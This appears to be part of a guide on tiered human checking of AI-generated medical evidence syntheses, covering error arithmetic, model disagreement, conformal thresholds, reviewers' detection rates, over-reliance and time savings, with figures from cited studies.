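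3. Rate how likely each claim is to be wrong.
4. Look up the level of scrutiny in a table written before the work starts.
5. Compare the claim with its source, and record the verdict, any correction and the reason for it.
6. After each batch, calculate the error rate for each kind of claim and adjust the tiers.

The table might look like this.

| Class of claim | Error unlikely | Error likely |
|---|---|---|
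| Minor | Spot check of one claim in ten | One expert |
| Major | One expert | Two experts |
| Critical | Two experts | Two experts |

When two experts check a claim, they work separately, as in adjudication. In a synthesis about the herbal tablet, the statement that insomnia is common would get a spot check. The number of extra minutes of sleep would go to one expert, or to two if the AI system had read it off a graph. The tablet's interaction with a blood thinner would always go to two. The likelihood of error makes no difference in the bottom row because estimates of it are often poor, and a critical claim that seems unlikely to be wrong can still hurt someone if it is.

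The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a similar principle in a January 2025 draft framework for AI models that supply evidence for decisions about drugs. The framework rates a model's risk by two factors: influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model's output rather than on other evidence, and consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision would do. The developer has to investigate separately how likely the model is to be wrong.

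The FDA's framework rates a model in a particular use, while tiered checking rates single claims, but influence, meaning how much a decision relies on the AI's output, matters for both. A mistake about a blood thinner's interactions could be fatal if the synthesis is all the doctor reads, but it will probably do no harm if the doctor always looks up drug interactions in a reference book before prescribing.

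### Calculating the errors that remain

The number of errors left after checking is the sum over all tiers of

claims × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a project has 50 high-stakes claims, 2% of them are wrong, and two experts each catch 70% of errors. If the experts miss errors independently, both will miss 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). The project would then have an expected 0.09 remaining errors (50 × 0.02 × 0.09), so about one such project in eleven would publish a high-stakes error.

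Now suppose the team misroutes five of the 50 claims to the tier where experts spot-check one in ten. The detection rate for those five is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. The expected number of undetected errors is 5 × 0.02 × 0.93, or 0.093, among those five and 0.081 among the other 45. The total is 0.174, nearly double what it would be with correct routing, and the five misrouted claims account for more than half of it.

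More spot checks would only partly solve this. If experts checked half of the low tier instead of a tenth, 0.146 errors would remain. If a second person reviewed the ratings and halved the number of misrouted claims, 0.132 would remain. Reviewing the ratings would also take much less time than hundreds of extra checks against sources, because rating a claim's consequences usually means reading one sentence.

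The 0.09 assumes that the experts miss errors independently. If half the errors are easy and each expert catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 45%, each expert still catches 70% overall. But the share of errors that both miss is then (0.05² + 0.55²)/2, or about 0.15 instead of 0.09.

The next table extends the example to a project with 1,000 claims, with the same 2% error rate throughout and no misrouting.

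| Tier | Claims | Scrutiny | Expert hours | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | Two experts | 10 | 0.09 |
| Middle | 200 | One expert | 20 | 1.2 |
| Low | 750 | One claim in ten | 7.5 | 13.95 |

If the experts spent the same 37.5 hours checking claims at random, 14.75 errors would remain, slightly fewer than the 15.24 in the table. But 0.74 of them would be in high-stakes claims, eight times as many as with tiered checking. Tiered checking doesn't make a synthesis more accurate overall, and advertising it as if it did would be misleading.

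The formula also helps to decide when a second expert is worthwhile. The first expert catches 70% of the errors in a group of claims, and the second catches 70% of the remaining 30%, or 21% of the original errors. If two claims are equally likely to be wrong, rechecking one is therefore a better use of time than checking the other for the first time only if an error in the already-checked claim would do at least 3.3 times as much damage.

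The team's records show whether its assumptions were realistic, but one batch contains little information. Even if the experts noticed every error they saw, finding none in the 75 spot checks would still be compatible with a 4% error rate in the low tier, so it would not justify relaxing the checks. A single critical error in that tier is a good reason to check every similar claim, because the AI system may have repeated the mistake. Experts also miss some errors, so the records understate the error rate. The team can estimate the size of this gap by planting errors and measuring what share the experts miss.

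### Rules and confidence as signals

The simplest way to route claims is by topic. A team might send everything about doses, side effects, drug interactions, children or pregnancy to the top tier. Anyone can inspect such rules, and they don't depend on the AI system's estimate of its own reliability. However, they can miss a dangerous claim that sounds harmless. A rule that flagged named side effects would not have caught the word "safe" that Llama 3.3 added to its summary of the dulaglutide trial.

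Past error rates can help rate how likely a claim is to be wrong. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, two models extracted data from eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients. Both models were fully correct on all 32 basic study characteristics, but on only 86% of outcomes and 69% of details about the repeat operation. A team could spot-check the study characteristics and have an expert check the details about the repeat operation.

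Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, found similar differences in another kind of work. Their AI agent searched databases and the web for evidence of what ten researchers' work had achieved, and summarised each benefit in a sentence. Two staff members at the University of Illinois Chicago reviewed its findings, and both kept 97% of those about careers but only 65% of those about benefits to communities. The agent had often presented routine activities, such as treating patients, as benefits of the research.

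Software can handle checks that need no judgement. After the review, Arvan and colleagues wrote a filter that would have flagged 21 of the 507 findings, including every rejected finding that had no source. Al Kalbani and colleagues had a script that could check quotations in a table, but they had to find and check the quotations in the written syntheses by hand. They suggest asking for a table along with the synthesis.

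How confidently an AI system words a claim is a poor signal of how well the literature supports it. Al Kalbani and colleagues instructed three tools not to describe anything as consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. When asked where the literature agreed, all three still produced answers that were more confident than the articles supported, and one described "absolute consensus".

A numerical confidence score might work better, but the team would first have to compare it with expert labels to see how many wrong claims get a high score. If 90% of claims get a high score and half of the errors are among them, sending experts only the other 10% leaves half the errors unchecked.

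### Disagreement between models

A team can also have several models do the same task and send a person the items on which they disagree. The knee surgery study tested this with 48 fields from each paper. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro worked separately with the same prompt, and a surgical trainee graded their answers against data extracted by people.

| Grades of the two answers | Fields | Share |
|---|---|---|
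| Both fully correct | 315 | 82.0% |
| Both partly correct | 28 | 7.3% |
| Both incorrect | 15 | 3.9% |
| One fully correct, the other not | 24 | 6.3% |
| One partly correct, the other incorrect | 2 | 0.5% |

At least one model was therefore fully correct on 339 fields, or 88.3%. The paper's abstract gives 95.1%, which doesn't match its own table.

The models' mistakes overlapped heavily. GPT-5.2 was incorrect on 25 fields and Gemini on 21. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 1.4 of these fields (25 × 21 / 384), but they shared 15. Some of the 15 could be mistakes in the human data, because nobody adjudicated the disagreements. Others may come from passages that are hard for any reader.

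This overlap limits how many faults comparing the two models can catch. GPT-5.2 was less than fully correct on 56 fields. The paper reports 342 fields on which both models gave the same fully or partly correct answer, which implies that 27 of the 28 partly correct pairs were identical. Comparing the models would then flag 14 of the 56 faulty fields (a quarter), or up to 29 (about half) if the models gave different answers wherever both were incorrect. Most of the undetected faults would be missing details rather than wrong values, so the comparison is more useful for catching wrong numbers.

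Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, used three models from different developers. A decision to keep or reject an abstract stood only if all three agreed, and a person decided the rest. Across six datasets, the models agreed on 57–85% of abstracts. Among those, they kept 85–100% of the studies that people had included.

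Hilkenmeier and colleagues compared this with a majority vote. In their own set of 471 abstracts, the vote had a recall of 92% and a precision of 78%. On the 402 abstracts where the models agreed unanimously, recall was 98% and precision was 92%. This comparison favors unanimity because it leaves out the 69 harder abstracts on which the models disagreed. A fairer test would include people's decisions on those 69 and compare results across all 471.

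The main danger of this scheme is that the models all reject a relevant abstract and no person sees it again. In the dataset with 85% recall, the models rejected about one in seven of the relevant abstracts on which they agreed. To detect such failures, Hilkenmeier and colleagues have several people screen 10–20% of the abstracts first. If the models do badly on this sample, the team goes back to screening by hand.

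However, the sample may be too small to detect a moderate problem. If a tenth of 2,500 abstracts are relevant, the sample would contain 25 to 50 relevant ones. Even if the models missed none of these, they could still be missing 6–11% of all relevant abstracts. The models used on the researchers' own data date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may agree more often and make fewer mistakes.

A person and a model can rate the same papers and leave the items they disagree on to someone else, but on difficult tasks they can disagree so often that this saves little work. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* reports that with AMSTAR, a checklist for systematic reviews, the two disagreed on 27–30% of items and were 91–95% accurate on the others. With PRECIS-2, which describes the design of clinical trials, they disagreed on 71–76% of items and were 80–86% accurate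 on the others.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods can turn any numerical risk score into a routing rule with a known failure rate. The team collects n claims that experts have found to be wrong and ranks them by the risk score they received before checking. If the team is willing to let a share α of wrong claims escape, it calculates

k = α × (n + 1)

and uses the kth lowest score as the threshold. Experts then check every new claim with a score at or above it. A new wrong claim is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 positions among the old ones, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is k/(n + 1), which equals α.

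With 99 wrong claims and α = 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 wrong claims, and exactly 19 of the 129 claims that doctors labelled for SciConBench were contradicted. With those 19, the threshold would be their lowest score, so a single wrong claim that scored as very safe could send nearly every new claim to the experts.

A 1% guarantee requires finding 99 wrong claims. If one claim in 1,000 contains a critical error, the team would have to check about 99,000 claims to find that many, so the method suits common errors better than rare critical ones. The guarantee is also an average over claims like those in the original set, and it no longer holds if a model update or a new topic changes the kinds of error. It covers only whether a wrong claim reaches an expert, who may still miss the error.

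### How well people catch errors

The 70% detection rate in the examples is an assumption, and some studies have found much lower rates. In 2008, researchers planted methodological errors in three reports of clinical trials and sent them to 607 peer reviewers, who found 27% of the errors. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California repeated the test with 15 language models in a preprint. According to the Polish news report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* from Geekweek, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors.

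The old papers may have been in the models' training data, so the team also planted errors in 58 trial reports from 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 found up to 99% of these. The Russian report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) gives average detection rates of 53–99% for the 15 models. According to the report, two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews with the reviewers' identities hidden. Both come from the same developer as the top-scoring model, although a fixed answer key left less room for bias.

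The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody had asked them to list every flaw, and a reviewer who finds one fatal problem has little reason to keep reading. Some of the standards that today's models apply were also not yet in general use in 2008. The models reported faults in 14–29% of the control cases, which had no planted errors. These counted as false alarms, but some may have been real faults, since the fault the models reported most often in unaltered papers was that the results did not support the conclusions.

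An expert who compares a single claim with its source has an easier job than a peer reviewer and should catch more than 27% of errors. But if two experts each caught only 27%, 0.53 errors would remain among the 50 high-stakes claims instead of 0.09.

Language models are less reliable checkers in some other tests. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), they failed to detect errors, gave papers inflated scores and described figures that nobody had shown them. The study recommends using them alongside human reviewers. Until someone explains why the results differ so much, a team should test its own model on planted errors before using it in the top tier.

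Arvan and colleagues' study shows that two careful reviewers can disagree about the same findings. The reviewers worked separately and had to open each source before deciding. Of the 507 findings, they both kept 414 (81.7%) and both rejected 31, but they disagreed on the other 62, giving a kappa of 0.43.

Both reviewers rejected 31 of the same findings, which were 42% of the 73 that B rejected and 61% of the 51 that A rejected. If every rejection had been a real error, we could estimate that A noticed 42% of errors and B noticed 61%. At those rates, an average of 0.23 errors would remain among the 50 high-stakes claims. But many rejections were matters of judgement, such as whether a source was authoritative or an achievement important enough, so the percentages probably underestimate how well the reviewers would catch a wrong number.

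The reviewers could also add findings that the agent had missed, but neither added any. The agent's list was probably incomplete. In a separate search for the same researchers' web profiles, the agent missed 18–24% of the profiles found by either it or human searchers. People who check a list tend to look at what is on it, so step 1 of tiered checking adds lines for expected harms.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues report that AI-extracted data were 91.0% accurate after human verification. The data comprised 9,341 elements from 63 studies, so about 840 elements were still inaccurate. This figure doesn't show how many errors the checkers caught. If the AI system's own error rate was 12%, the checkers removed a quarter of the errors, and if it was 30%, they removed 70%. A team can calculate this share if it keeps the AI system's original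 output.

### Relying too much on the AI system

People may also catch fewer errors because the AI system's answer influences their own. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read neurological intensive care cases along with AI advice. The physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% when the advice had not been steered this way. Only two physicians noticed the manipulation.

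These physicians were treating imaginary patients rather than checking claims against sources, and manipulated advice may be more persuasive than an ordinary mistake. So the detection rate of two in 225 doesn't apply directly to a checking team. Still, the effect was large enough that it is risky to count it as a check when a doctor only reads a synthesis before using it.

Over-reliance can also make two experts miss the same error, because both have read the same convincing sentence. In the top tier, one expert could reduce this risk by looking up the answer in the source before seeing the AI system's version, while the other checks the claim in the usual way. Planted errors can also help keep checkers alert, since at an error rate of 2% they would otherwise see 49 correct claims for every wrong one.

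### Whether checking erases the time saved

A common objection to human checking is that it takes as long as doing the work by hand. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* supports this for one workflow, in which reviewers checked and corrected the output of ExaCT, a data extraction tool that predates today's language models. They needed a median of 13.8 minutes per trial, compared with 16.4 minutes to extract the data by hand. Over 75 trials, the tool saved only 3.7 of 21.6 hours.

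The tool saved much more time when it replaced one of the two reviewers. Extraction by one person and verification by another took 32.3 hours, while one person correcting the tool's output took 17.9 hours. But part of that saving comes from removing a human check.

Newer systems leave less to correct. In Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues' comparison, AI-assisted extraction saved a median of 41 minutes per study, even after counting the time people spent on verification. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports that screening, bias ratings and data extraction took an AI system about 10 hours and human reviewers working in duplicate about 116.

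The study recommends that a person verify the AI system's results, which would add to the 10 hours unless they already include it. In the ExaCT study, verifying another person's extraction took about half as long as doing the extraction. At that rate, one person would need about 29 hours to verify work that took two people a combined 116 hours, which would still save three quarters of the human time.

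Arvan and colleagues report the largest saving, with a median of 14 minutes of review per researcher instead of the 15 hours that staff estimated for manual work. Two reviewers need 28 minutes between them. The speed is a little worrying because, with a median of 44.5 findings per researcher, a reviewer spent about 19 seconds on each, including the time to open the source. That may be enough to confirm that a web page belongs to the right person, but it is hardly enough to check a claim against a clinical trial. At six minutes per finding, the review would take about 4.5 hours, which is still far less than 15.

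The objection is strongest for short answers. A synthesis with 30 claims takes three hours to check at six minutes per claim, but the specialists who wrote answers for ScholarQABench took 56 minutes on average. Someone who wants every sentence checked would be better off asking a specialist to write the answer, although nobody would have checked that answer either. If only three of the 30 claims are critical, two experts can check them in a combined 36 minutes. The AI system then saves time only if readers can accept that nobody has checked the other 27.
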